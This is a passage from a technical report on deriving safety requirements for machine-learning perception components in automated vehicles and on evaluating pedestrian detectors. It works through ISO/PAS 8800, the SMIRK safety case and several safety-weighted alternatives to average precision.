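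For known difficult conditions, the most useful requirement may be the duty to report. If the AI system does not fully meet its safety requirements, or meets them in only part of the input space, its developer must report this to the developers of the surrounding system. Suppose a supplier reports that its detector reaches its target by day but not on unlit roads. The carmaker can then modify the rest of the system or restrict the function. This only helps if the supplier has computed results for each condition separately, because a single score over all images would not reveal the problem.

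Nolte and colleagues object that ISO/PAS 8800 requires traceability from the system's safety down to the AI component without offering a method. The standard assumes that the system-level requirements already exist. The objection seems fair, since calculating misses per image from injuries per kilometre is part of the missing method. They add that the difficulty is not unique to AI, because researchers have not yet agreed on good safety measures for the whole vehicle.

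The 2024 text is still the published edition, but ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. ISO abandoned a plan for a new two-part specification and is now preparing a full International Standard. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, became a registered project in October 2026. Part 2 will contain general requirements for any kind of AI, and ISO plans later parts that refine them for specific methods such as machine learning. An annex to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems* (2025) applies the 2024 text to automated driving. According to *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, work on a report applying the text to use cases began in June 2026.

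### From missed stop signs to a share of frames

The BSI guide's worked example is a learned component that detects traffic signs for an automated vehicle. Hawkins starts with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles of driving. Dividing this by the number of stop signs the car can expect to meet over that distance gives the permitted probability of missing any one sign. The car receives many frames of each sign as it approaches, so the system architect then specifies in how many of them the component must detect the sign for the car to respond safely. The distance at which detection has to begin depends on the car's speed and braking ability. The resulting requirement is that the component must detect stop signs, in their correct location, in 95% of frames where one exists within 80 metres.

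The route is sensible, but most of the numbers along it have no published derivation.

| Number | What it limits | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Missed stop signs per 1,000 miles | Failures of the whole system | A vehicle safety analysis; Hawkins gives no value |
| 95% of frames | Missed signs | Frame rate and decision rule; no calculation |
| 80 metres | The range in which the 95% applies | Top speed and worst-case braking; no values |
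| 99% per frame | False detections | Assumptions about the vehicle and its surroundings; no calculation |
| 1.2 metres | Error in a sign's position | Road layouts and sign orientation; no calculation |
| 0.90 mean average precision | All these errors together | A judgement about the trade-off between them |

The 80 metres is at least plausible for a car on urban and slower rural roads. If the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 3 m/s², it can stop within 80 metres from about 69 km/h, but it would need about 156 metres from 100 km/h. A developer who copied the figure for a faster car would therefore have an unsafe requirement.

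The 95% is harder to justify, because it does not determine how many signs the car misses. At 50 km/h a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds, or 58 frames at ten per second. If the misses are scattered, the detector misses each sign in about three frames and the car still stops every time. But a detector that finds 19 of every 20 signs in every frame and never finds the other one also reaches 95%. With 100 stop signs per 1,000 miles (an invented figure), the first detector would miss none and the second would miss five. Whether either result is tolerable depends on the number Hawkins leaves open. A requirement on frames therefore needs a second requirement that limits consecutive misses.

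The requirement on false detections also depends on the later stages. Its wording is awkward, but it appears to mean that the component must correctly report no sign in more than 99% of frames without one. At ten frames per second, a component just inside this limit could falsely detect a stop sign about once every ten seconds on average. The car could be safe only if the decision software ignored isolated detections, and the more strictly it did so, the more frames of a real sign it would need before responding.

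To make the requirements usable in training, Hawkins combines them into one score, the mean average precision. Testers lower the confidence threshold step by step, plot precision against recall and take the area under the curve, which is the average precision for one class of object. The score is the mean over all classes, though here the requirement covers only stop signs. It must be at least 0.90. Suppose a detector finds the sign in 90% of frames without any false alarms and never finds it in the rest, whatever the threshold. Its average precision is 0.90, but it fails the 95% requirement. Hawkins says the developer must justify why 0.90 satisfies all the original requirements, but he outlines how only for the position error. For missed signs, the justification would fail without further evidence.

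The component must reach 0.90 across a range of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. In tests with artificial haze, the selected model reached 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. Hawkins does not relate this scale to the requirement's fog levels, which run from none to high. If a haze level of 0.5 is less severe than high fog, the component meets its requirement in only part of the input space, and the duty to report applies.

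The data have a similar problem. The vehicle was meant for Britain, but the roughly 52,000 images were taken on German roads with a different camera. The developer removed signs not used in Britain and checked that the cameras were comparable. Too few images showed heavy rain, so the developer added synthetic ones, some made with generative AI. This satisfies the requirement that the data include every viable combination of conditions, but it doesn't establish how closely a detector's errors in synthetic rain match its errors in real rain.

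A stop sign is also easier to detect than a pedestrian. It stands still, its shape is standard, and the car can use a map to know where to expect it.

### SMIRK's requirements and where they come from

SMIRK, the simulated braking system for an empty country road in daylight, has a public safety case for its pedestrian recognition component. Borg and colleagues chose an ODD close to ideal so that they could complete the case. The ODD excludes night, bad weather, other traffic, dirty sensors, pedestrians who change speed or direction, and anyone sitting or lying on the road. It also excludes parked cars, so the scenario of the pedestrian stepping out between them cannot arise.

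The requirements apply once the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds. The table lists the main ones and the results on the verification data, which are images the developers kept out of training.

| Requirement | Limit | Pedestrian detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
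| False alarms per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

SMIRK must also locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres, and its largest error was under 13 centimetres. The percentages in the first two rows are slightly inaccurate because Borg and colleagues divide by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Of the people present within 80 metres, the detector alone found 99.9%.

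At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, a stationary pedestrian four seconds away is 78 metres ahead, just inside the 80-metre range. The team took the four-second figure from an earlier system with the same architecture and checked it against braking distances.

The percentages are less well justified. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from an example in the guidance they followed and adapted other requirements from earlier research. Their tests of SMIRK show that 93% is achievable, but not that missing up to 7% of pedestrians is safe enough. They do not derive any of these percentages from a limit on injuries. In their hazard analysis, they rate how severe and how controllable a missed pedestrian would be, but they set no limit on how often one may occur.

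Unlike the stop-sign example, SMIRK has a requirement on sequences. In 99% of sequences of five consecutive images, the component may miss a pedestrian at most once. At ten images per second, this prevents most gaps longer than a tenth of a second. However, the results tables allow more misses in up to 3% of sequences, while the written requirement allows them in only 1%. The complete component had more than one miss in 2.3% of sequences, so it met the limit in the tables but not the written one. The independent verification still concluded that SMIRK met every requirement.

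The anomaly detector caused the failure, since the pedestrian detector stayed far below 1% on its own. The anomaly detector's design also makes runs of misses more likely. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A large difference between the two suggests that the image is unlike the training data, so SMIRK rejects the object. Under a rule the team calls "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", SMIRK keeps rejecting that object in all later images. A single wrong rejection of a real person therefore means that SMIRK will not brake for them at all. The team switched the anomaly detector off for objects closer than 10 metres, where its results were highly unreliable.

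### Which pedestrians SMIRK missed

The training and test images all came from the simulator, which offered eight human figures. Each one crossed the road from either side or walked along it in 616 scenarios, at distances of 10 to 100 metres and speeds of up to 4 m/s. Borg and colleagues used three figures for training: a man in casual clothes, a man in business clothes and a woman in business-casual clothes. They used two others for internal tests and reserved a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker for verification. This split makes the verification test harder and more informative, because none of its figures appeared in the training images. The drawback is that the finished component was trained without any images of children.

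The component still did well overall, but on the verification data the anomaly detector added 2,762 misses, all within 50 metres of the car, where there is least time to brake. The construction worker accounts for 2,546 of them. Over all distances, the complete component missed him in 3.8% of images and the businesswoman in 0.13%. Presumably his work clothes looked too different from the training data, although Borg and colleagues do not discuss the case. Their table lists him under "males", and he was the only man in the verification data.

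The SMIRK safety case identifies children as the most troublesome group and shows that SMIRK meets its requirements for them, with 0.81% missed within 50 metres. It gives no such figure for the construction worker, but the published counts imply that SMIRK missed him at least 2,591 times within 50 metres, in about 29,000 images. That is roughly 9%, above the limit of 7%, although the result for all pedestrians together was well within it at 3.2%. SMIRK must also meet a separate requirement to recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance. This is a serious weakness even within SMIRK's narrow operational design domain, because road workers are among the people a car is most likely to find standing on the road.

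SMIRK did even worse on pedestrians cut off by the edge of the image, missing 22% of them. Borg and colleagues call this group occluded, but nothing stood in front of these people, so the result doesn't show how well SMIRK detects pedestrians hidden behind objects. Beyond 80 metres, where the requirements do not apply, SMIRK missed about a quarter of the children, who occupy only a few pixels at that distance.

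The team also tested the complete system in the simulator. Six variables, such as the pedestrian's appearance and the car's speed, gave 2,430 combinations, from which the team selected 25 scenarios meant to cover every pair of values at least once. SMIRK began to brake as soon as the predicted time to collision fell below four seconds in all 25, and it avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit the pedestrian at almost full speed. Both collisions counted as passes because the requirement is only to start braking when a collision is imminent. This is reasonable for an emergency braking system, which cannot always stop the car in time, but it is weaker than the goal of preventing collisions, which Nolte and colleagues set for an automated car that can slow down before anyone appears.

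### The safety case as an argument

A safety case consists of claims, the reasons that connect them, and the evidence that supports them. SMIRK's safety case follows AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York whose lead author also wrote the BSI example. AMLAS divides the work into six stages and prescribes 34 documents, data sets and other items, from a description of the operating environment to a log of erroneous behaviour.

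The top claim in SMIRK's case is that, within the ODD, the pedestrian recognition component meets the safety requirements the system places on it. To support this, Borg and colleagues argue that they translated those requirements correctly into machine learning requirements. Reviewers from the participating organisations formally inspected the requirements. The team then argues that the data are sufficient, based on checks of their relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Next, they address how the developers chose and trained the model. For verification, engineers from a company that had taken no part in developing the model tested it on the reserved images. Finally, the team argues that the requirements still hold when the component runs as part of the whole system, using the simulated scenarios as evidence.

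This structure lets a critic locate a weakness precisely, but someone still has to compare the evidence with the claim. Evidence that 2.3% of sequences contain repeated misses cannot support a claim that at most 1% do. The team would have to justify the looser limit or change the anomaly detector, and every claim above this one remains open until it does. SMIRK's average precision alone, which was 0.988 within 80 metres, would not have revealed the problem. The formal structure did not prevent it, and the independent testers accepted the result.

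The safety case also depends on assumptions that it does not test. Its first stage explicitly assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct, including how many misses are acceptable. Another assumption is that an attentive driver will handle any object SMIRK rejects as an anomaly. A car without such a driver would need a different response, such as slowing down.

Another claim in the verification stage is that the test platform represents the platform on which the component will operate. This is easy to support for SMIRK because both are the same simulator, and Borg and colleagues state that SMIRK must never run in a real vehicle. For a real car, the developer would have to show that errors on simulated images predict errors on the road. Several details of SMIRK's data suggest that this would be difficult. Hardly anything in the background varies apart from moving clouds. The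 only objects SMIRK had to distinguish from people were simple shapes such as cones and cubes, while a real roadside has bushes, posts and animals. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. In earlier work, members of the team also found that very similar scenarios could produce considerably different results in two simulators, so a simulator's agreement with the real world cannot be assumed.

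Simulation does have advantages for a safety case. The simulator supplies the exact position of every pedestrian, which removes most labelling errors, and developers can repeat each scenario with one variable changed. They can also test situations too dangerous to stage with real people, such as a child running in front of a car at dozens of speeds and angles. Simulated tests can therefore find weaknesses such as the one with the construction worker, even if the miss rate would be different on a road.

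Borg and colleagues plausibly expect that the arguments about data and deployment would change the most if SMIRK were adapted to real vehicles. They also expect its requirements to carry over, which is doubtful, at least for the numerical limits. How many misses a car can be allowed depends on how often it meets pedestrians, which is far more often on a city street than on an empty country road. With the same limit on injuries per kilometre and everything else equal, if a car meets a hundred times as many pedestrians, its allowed failure rate per encounter is one hundredth as high.

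## Which missed pedestrians matter: measures beyond average accuracy

A developer who has set a limit on failed encounters with pedestrians must still check whether a detector stays within it. Most comparisons of pedestrian detectors use average precision, log-average miss rate or both. These scores are of limited help because they count boxes in separate images and weight every labelled pedestrian equally.

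### Average precision and log-average miss rate

Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, write average precision, the area under the curve of precision against recall, as a sum over all confidence thresholds, from the highest to the lowest:

average precision = Σ (recall − recall at the previous threshold) × precision

In the invented night images with ten pedestrians and four false alarms, the detector's five most confident boxes are all correct, so precision stays at 1 until recall reaches 0.5. Precision at the next four hits is 6/7, 7/8, 8/10 and 9/13, because false alarms are ranked among them. Each hit raises recall by 0.1, so the average precision is 0.1 × (5 + 0.86 + 0.88 + 0.80 + 0.69) = 0.82. The detector never boxes the tenth pedestrian, who therefore adds nothing to the sum.

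Benchmarks compute average precision in different ways. As Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025) explain in *EPSM*, some first replace each precision with the highest precision at that recall or any greater one. An older version then averages only the values at eleven evenly spaced recalls from 0 to 1, which would give the same night detector 0.84. The rule for matching boxes affects the score far more. On nuScenes, a large set of recordings from city driving, a box counts as a hit if its centre is close enough to the centre of the labelled object. In Ceccarelli and Montecchi's tests on cars, the camera-based detector FCOS had an average precision of 0.12 with a limit of half a metre and 0.80 with a limit of four metres, for the same boxes.

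Log-average miss rate combines the miss rate with the number of false alarms per image. Testers fix nine values between 0.01 and 1 false alarm per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. For each value they find the lowest miss rate, m, that the detector can reach without raising more false alarms than that. The score is the geometric mean of the nine miss rates, so lower is better:

log-average miss rate = exp((ln m₁ + ln m₂ + … + ln m₉) / 9)

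If the ten pedestrians are spread over five images, a single false alarm is 0.2 per image. The six lowest values are below that, so the detector is allowed no false alarms there and misses 50% of the pedestrians. At the other three values (0.32, 0.56 and 1) it misses 30%, 20% and 10%. The geometric mean of the nine miss rates is 36%.

Both scores summarise many thresholds, but a car uses only one. The night detector's average precision is 0.82 whether the developer sets the threshold at 0.70, where it finds five of the ten people, or at 0.25, where it finds nine. The log-average miss rate covers a limited range of false-alarm rates, but that range may not suit the car. At ten images per second, it runs from one false alarm every ten seconds to ten every second. SMIRK, which brakes at full force, had a limit of one false alarm per thousand images, well below the lowest of the nine values.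 A system that waits for several detections before braking could tolerate more false alarms, so the relevant part of the curve depends on the rest of the car.

### Stopping distance and direction of travel

Neither score depends on how fast the car is going. The distance it needs to stop is

stopping distance = speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking deceleration)

With a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 69 metres from 100 km/h. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian standing in the lane 40 metres ahead. At 50 km/h the car has 19 metres to spare, so at ten images per second the detector could miss the person in thirteen consecutive images and the car would still stop in time. At 100 km/h the car would hit the person at about 73 km/h even if the detector found them immediately, and one more missed image would add about 3 km/h.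 The misses that made this collision unavoidable happened beyond 69 metres, where the person occupied fewer pixels and was harder to detect.

The importance of a miss also depends on the pedestrian's direction of travel. The vehicle does not need to react to a pedestrian 15 metres ahead who has just left the road and is walking away from it, but it does need to react to one who is about to step off the kerb. In this report, a safety-relevant miss is a miss, or a run of misses, of a pedestrian to whom the vehicle would have to react to avoid harm.

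Critical pedestrians are a small minority in ordinary recordings. In *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving*, Lyssenko, Pimplikar and colleagues (2024) counted a pedestrian in the nuScenes dataset as critical if a collision was possible within 1.7 seconds and the person was less than 20 metres away. Only 159 labelled pedestrians, or 2.1%, met both conditions, so a detector could miss all of them and lose only about two percentage points of recall.

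The simplest remedy is to score each range of distances separately. Si and colleagues propose this for city driving, with ranges of 10 to 20 metres and 30 to 50 metres, based on braking distances of 10 metres from 30 km/h and 29 metres from 50 km/h. These braking distances cannot both apply to the same car on the same road, since braking distance grows at most with the square of speed, but the proposal does not depend on the exact figures. Scoring by distance is easy to understand and requires no prediction of behaviour. However, it does not account for direction, so a person on a café terrace counts as much as one in the lane at the same distance.

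### Runs of misses

The thirteen images that the car at 50 km/h can safely lose are consecutive, but average precision would be the same if testers shuffled all the images of a drive. As with the stop signs, the score therefore does not show whether the misses are scattered or concentrated on a few people.

If the detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of images and the misses are independent, the probability that it misses the person in five given consecutive images is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. The probability of at least one such run in three seconds, or thirty images, is about 0.7%.

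Darkness can make these figures far too low. Suppose that a quarter of pedestrians are on unlit stretches of road, where the detector misses them in 65% of images, and that it misses the others in only 5%. The average miss rate is still 20%, but the probability of missing a pedestrian in five given images is 2.9% (0.25 × 0.65⁵), about ninety times the 0.032% (0.2⁵) for a uniform miss rate. This calculation still assumes that misses of the same person in the dark are independent from one image to the next. If the detector instead misses some people in every image and never misses others, the probability is 20%.

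A tracker can bridge a short gap in detections only if the detector has already found the pedestrian, so a run of misses is usually worse at the start of an encounter than in the middle. Misses also matter more at close range. At 50 km/h, five consecutive misses between 60 and 55 metres do not affect the outcome, but five starting at 22 metres cause the car to hit a pedestrian it would otherwise have stopped for.

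Developers can measure runs of misses by recording the longest run for each pedestrian in a recorded sequence, at the threshold the car will use. SMIRK's limit on repeated misses in five consecutive images is a requirement of this kind. Many public data sets have too few labelled images per second for this measurement. For example, nuScenes has labels for only two images per second, so a run of five misses at ten images per second would include only one labelled image and look the same as a single miss.

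### Scoring a miss by the harm it could cause

Several research groups have tried to put distance, speed, direction and delay into a single score. One of the broadest attempts is the metric that Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* and first presented at a conference in 2020. It starts from two ordinary scores, one for detection and one for tracking, whose weights add up to 1:

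safety score = detection weight × detection score + tracking weight × tracking score

detection score = (detection accuracy + mean overlap) / 2

detection accuracy = 1 − (misses + false alarms) / labelled objects

Three corrections then lower the result. The first reduces the overlap of boxes that fit badly, and does so more for close objects. The second penalizes dangerous misses. The method predicts where every object will be over a period slightly longer than the car needs to stop, and checks whether it comes closer than a safe distance. If the detector missed such an object, the method estimates the impact speed and multiplies the image's score by 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injuries, 0.5 for serious injuries and 0 for a probable death. Only the worst miss in the image counts. The third depends on how long an object was inside the safe distance before the system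 perceived it. The inputs therefore include the position, speed and type of every object, and the car's own speed and braking. Because the braking value depends on the weather, the same detections score lower on a slippery road.

In one scene from KITTI, an older set of road recordings, the detector found five of nine objects (56% recall) and raised no false alarms (100% precision). One of the missed objects was a cyclist on a collision course, so the safety score was 0. Volk and colleagues had raised the speeds in the recording to create the collision course, so the scene is more an illustration of the formula than a finding about the detector.

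They also compared three image-based detectors. The table gives the mean average precision followed by the safety score.

| Test data | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | RRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI recordings | 0.51 / 0.48 | 0.64 / 0.46 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| Simulated motorway | 0.21 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.11 | 0.04 / 0.19 |
| Simulated crossing | 0.35 / 0.20 | 0.12 / 0.14 | 0.09 / 0.16 |
| Simulated country road | 0.60 / 0.78 | 0.30 / 0.52 | 0.14 / 0.79 |

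On the KITTI recordings, Faster R-CNN is clearly ahead of YOLOv3 in average precision but slightly behind it in safety score. On the motorway, RRC ranks last in average precision but first in safety score. Volk and colleagues explain that it found the fewest objects but the most of those that mattered for a collision. However, RRC found only 4% of the objects on the motorway, and its safety score of 0.19, the highest of the three, falls in the lowest of their five classes, so these results are a reason to reject all three detectors there rather than choose RRC.

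RRC's score on the country road is hard to reconcile with the formula. The detector found 14% of the objects, so its detection accuracy cannot exceed 0.14 and its detection score cannot exceed 0.57, even with perfect overlap. The scene contains only two objects, one of them distant and irrelevant to safety. Volk and colleagues presumably left the distant object out of the calculation, although the published formula includes it. These results combine all types of road user, so they don't show how the detectors compare on pedestrians.

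Some of the same researchers published EPSM, an environmental perception safety metric, in December 2025. They dropped tracking and detection time, which they considered too closely correlated with the other parts, and added the detection of lanes. Each object gets a weight, which is its criticality (how necessary it is to detect the object) multiplied by the severity of a collision, both between 0 and 1. The object score is

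object score = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

where w stands for the weights and c for the criticalities. The factors 16 and 4 are meant to give the worst misses the most influence. The formula makes sense only if an object that the detector found has a weight of zero, which the paper does not state. A separate formula then combines the object score with the lane score and pulls the result towards the worse of the two.

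For pedestrians, the severity comes from a statistical model of real accidents. With speed in km/h, it gives

probability of death = 1 / (1 + exp(8.0941 − 0.0012 × speed² − 0.0525 × age))

For a 40-year-old this is about 5% at 50 km/h and over 99% at 100 km/h. Combined with a similar formula for serious injury, it gives a severity of 0.64 at 50 km/h and 1.0 at 100 km/h. If three pedestrians all have a criticality of 1 and the detector misses one, recall is 67% at both speeds, but the object score is 0.51 at 50 km/h and 0.24 at 100 km/h.

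EPSM treats slower collisions too leniently. When the modelled probability of death or serious injury is below 50%, the metric counts the pedestrian as unharmed and keeps the severity under 0.4. For a 40-year-old, this applies to every impact below about 38 km/h, even though the model gives a 34% chance of death or serious injury at 30 km/h.

The definition of criticality for pedestrians is also questionable. A pedestrian's criticality is 1 inside a circle whose radius is the distance they can walk in four seconds, about 5 to 6 metres. Taken literally, this means 5 to 6 metres from the car. A car travelling at 50 km/h needs 21 metres to stop, so it would be too late to avoid anyone inside the circle by braking.

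Gamerdinger and colleagues tested EPSM on 159 simulated accidents and report that its safety scores agree with the ordinary scores in most scenarios. In one accident, the system misses a car approaching from the left. As the two cars converge, the object score falls from 0.74 to 0.04, as it should, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93. The test does not rank detectors, because the misses came from a statistical model of a sensor rather than a real detector.

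The labels for such scores deserve caution because they differ between papers. Volk and colleagues call a score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good". EPSM keeps the boundaries of the five classes but labels the same range "bad".

### Weighted precision and recall

Ceccarelli and Montecchi keep the familiar ratios and change only how much each object counts. They calculate how far away the object is now, how close it will come to the car if both keep their present speed and direction, and how long it will take to get there. Each of the three values, x, becomes a score:

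score = 1 − (x / limit)², or 0 if x exceeds the limit

criticality = 1 − (1 − distance score) × (1 − closest-approach score) × (1 − time score)

Weighted recall is then roughly the total criticality of the objects found divided by that of all labelled objects, though the numerator uses the detector's own estimates of position and speed. If the detector places the people it finds too close to the car, their overestimated criticality can offset part of a miss. Weighted precision treats false alarms in the same way, so a false detection of a pedestrian in the lane lowers it more than one on a distant pavement. The area under the weighted precision-recall curve is the critical average precision.

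The three limits strongly affect the criticality. With limits of 25 metres, 5 metres and 2 seconds, one of the settings in the experiments, a pedestrian standing 40 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h and 3 metres to the side of its path has a criticality of 0.64. A pedestrian standing 10 metres behind the same car has a criticality of 0.84, even though the car is driving away, because the distance score does not depend on direction. A person directly in the car's path always has a criticality of 1, however far away, because one full score is enough to produce that value. *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024) instead combines the three scores as a weighted sum, so one full score no longer guarantees a criticality of 1.

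Ceccarelli and Montecchi ranked nine detectors on the cars in nuScenes under 1,500 combinations of limits. Their ranking differed from the ranking by average precision in 567 combinations when the matching limit was half a metre, and in 1,425 when it was four metres. Many of the changes were between detectors with nearly equal scores. With the half-metre limit, the leader in average precision had 0.722 and the runner-up 0.717. In one of the combinations with the largest differences, the runner-up overtook it with 0.7903 against 0.7895. The two camera-based detectors, which were far behind the others, stayed in the last two places in all 1,500 combinations.

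The choice between detectors of similar quality may therefore depend on the limits. Ceccarelli and Montecchi want the limits to suit the application, which is sensible as long as the developer fixes them before seeing the results. Otherwise a supplier could search the 1,500 combinations for one that ranks its own detector first.

### Which pedestrians count as critical

A car follows a fairly predictable curve, but a pedestrian can stop or turn within a step. Lyssenko and colleagues therefore compute the pedestrian's reachable set, which is every place the person could get to within a given time, instead of extending the person's present path in a straight line. They do the same for the car within its lane. The time to collision is the earliest moment at which the two sets overlap, when a collision first becomes possible, even if it is unlikely.

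Lyssenko and colleagues used this measure in training as well as in testing. Training adjusts a detector to reduce its loss, a number that grows with its errors. The usual loss for this kind of detector multiplies the error on each object by (1 − p)², where p is the probability the detector assigned to the correct class, so easy objects count for little. The researchers changed the exponent from 2 to 2 minus the pedestrian's criticality. For a pedestrian with p = 0.6 and a criticality of 1, the factor rises from 0.16 to 0.4, so the error counts 2.5 times as much.

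| Detector and loss | Average precision | Recall of critical pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| FCOS, usual loss | 0.476 | 91.8% |
| FCOS, adapted loss | 0.474 | 95.0% |
| RetinaNet, usual loss | 0.441 | 88.1% |
| RetinaNet, adapted loss | 0.440 | 90.6% |

The adapted loss gives both detectors better recall of critical pedestrians than the usual loss, though very slightly lower average precision. This difference in ranking matters for a braking system, but it rests on small numbers. Of 159 critical pedestrians, FCOS missed about 13 with the usual loss and 8 with the adapted loss, while RetinaNet missed about 19 and 15. Since nuScenes labels the same person every half second, FCOS's five fewer misses may involve only two or three people.

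The experiment also suggests that weighting pedestrians by distance alone may be enough for training. When Lyssenko and colleagues did this, FCOS again detected 95.0% of the critical pedestrians, though its average precision dropped to 0.463.

The choice of measure makes a greater difference in tests. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (Gamerdinger, Schwarzenberger and colleagues, 2026) checked how well several measures identify the critical pedestrians in simulated traffic. The researchers labelled the critical pedestrians themselves, by combining older measures with a geometric test of where each person could go.

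| Measure | Share of critical pedestrians it flags | Share of flagged pedestrians who are critical |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision on present course | 3% | 99% |
| Safe distances (RSS) | 28% | 61% |
| New measure for pedestrians | 45% | 96% |
| Time to accident | 97% | 9% |

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is the set of distance formulas that Volk and colleagues also use. The new measure assumes that a pedestrian can walk at up to 2.8 m/s in any direction, with somewhat more reach forwards, and flags the pedestrian if the area they can reach overlaps the area the car can reach. It also flags everyone on the road ahead within twice the braking distance.

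Time to collision fails to flag 97% of the pedestrians labelled critical because a person waiting at the kerb is not on a collision course until they start to cross. A safety score that counted only the pedestrians it flags would not penalise a detector for missing any of that 97%. Time to accident, by contrast, flags so many people that a score based on it would hardly differ from ordinary recall.

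Gamerdinger and colleagues also trained a statistical model on the labels, and it flagged 94% of the critical objects of all types with few errors. This figure probably overstates the model's performance. They chose its decision threshold on the test data, and if they divided the data by object or image instead of by recorded sequence, the training data contained almost the same situations as the test data. There is also no agreed definition of a critical pedestrian, so a high score shows only that the model reproduces this team's labels.

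### From boxes to the planner's decision

A detector can also endanger a pedestrian whom it finds. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection*, point out that a box one metre too far away and a box one metre too close can have the same overlap with the true one. The first is more dangerous, because the planner believes it has more room than it does. Their measure for a matched box is

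box score = share of the labelled box covered in the driver's view × distance ratio

The distance ratio is 1 if the detected box is no farther away than the labelled one, and less than 1 if it is farther. For a pedestrian 20 metres away whose box is at 21 metres, it is about 0.95. Averaging the ratio over objects and object types, and then averaging the result with the standard nuScenes score, gives an overall score that also reflects misses and false alarms. In a comparison of nine models, PGD and BEVFusion did well on the usual scores but less well on this measure. The measure is helpful for pedestrians the detector has found, but a long run of misses affects it only through the nuScenes score, which counts every image separately.

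Planner-centric measures avoid choosing weights for distance or direction. Testers run the planner twice on the same scene, once with the labelled objects and once with the detector's output, and compare its decisions. If the planner gives a probability to each possible action, one way to express the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

divergence = Σ p × ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability of an action given the labelled objects, and q is its probability given the detected ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the planner has a 95% probability of braking for a pedestrian in the lane, and that this falls to 10% when the detector misses the person. The divergence is 2.0. If the detector misses someone on the far pavement and the probability of braking falls only from 4% to 2%, the divergence is 0.008. The first miss counts about 250 times as much as the second, and nobody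 has to set a distance beyond which pedestrians are irrelevant. False alarms are also weighted by how much they change the plan.

### The assumptions inside the measures

The main objection to planner-centric measures is that they score the detector and the planner together. A planner that hardly reacts to pedestrians would make almost every miss look harmless. A cautious planner that slows down near every parked car would also reduce the measured effect of a miss, and the two cases cannot be told apart from the score, although only the cautious planner reduces the danger. A supplier that sells the same detector to three carmakers would have three scores, and each could change with a software update. A different plan may also be no more dangerous, since braking and changing lane may both avoid the same person.

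One reply is that a score that ignored the planner would be misleading. Whether a missed pedestrian at 40 metres matters does depend on how fast the planner drives the car. This reply is convincing for a carmaker assessing a finished system, but less useful for a supplier or researcher who has no access to the planner. Liao and colleagues designed their measure for common 3D boxes partly for this reason. They defend it by comparing its scores with collisions in simulated driving.

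Measures that don't use a planner still make assumptions about how the car will move. Lyssenko and colleagues assume that it stays in its lane at constant speed. They found that a slow car then has a small reachable set, so a pedestrian right next to it can appear uncritical even though the car may be about to accelerate. They therefore included distance in the criticality measure and separately reported 1,126 potentially critical pedestrians, who are within 20 metres but have a longer time to collision.

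Assumptions about how people move are harder to fix. Ceccarelli and Montecchi assume constant speed and direction, and leave out acceleration because errors in estimating it would add too much noise. That may be reasonable for the cars they tested, but a similar assumption works badly for pedestrians, as the 3% result for time to collision shows. Reachable sets are the obvious alternative and are more cautious, but they are less useful in busy streets. At 2.8 m/s a person can cover more than 8 metres in three seconds, so on a narrow street nearly everyone on both pavements counts as critical. The measure then no longer separates the dangerous misses from the rest, though it still excludes people who are far away or behind the car.

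Average precision also rests on an assumption, because it gives every pedestrian equal weight. Missing someone 80 metres away on a side street counts as much as missing someone in front of the bumper, even though the nearer person matters more. This is a good argument against relying on average precision alone, but it does not show that any particular set of weights is right. When two measures with different assumptions rank the same detectors differently, a developer has to look at the individual misses behind the difference.

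Much of this dispute disappears if developers publish two simpler figures alongside the combined score. The first is recall at the threshold the car will use, counting only pedestrians who are on or beside its path and within its stopping distance at top speed. The second is the longest run of consecutive misses for each pedestrian. These figures require assumptions about speed, delay, braking and path width, but anyone who disagrees with an assumption can change it and recalculate.

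## Measuring performance condition by condition

A developer who pools day and night data when computing recall within the stopping distance, or the longest run of misses, can still overlook a failure on unlit roads. Calculating a separate score for each condition is simple, but reliable scores need far more data than most test sets contain.

### Weights in the test set and on the road

Recall over a whole test set is a weighted mean of the recalls in the separate conditions:

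pooled recall = Σ (share of the labelled people who appear in a condition × recall in that condition)

The weights depend on where and when the images were taken. BDD100K, a large set of driving images from Berkeley, has labels for weather and time of day. *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, 2026) lists 3,929 night images among the 10,000 in its validation set, or 39%. But fewer people are out at night, and only 23% of the labelled people in the city, residential and motorway images appear at night. Night therefore has a weight of about 23% in pooled recall. If a detector found 70% of people by day and 50% at night (invented figures), its pooled recall would be about 65%.

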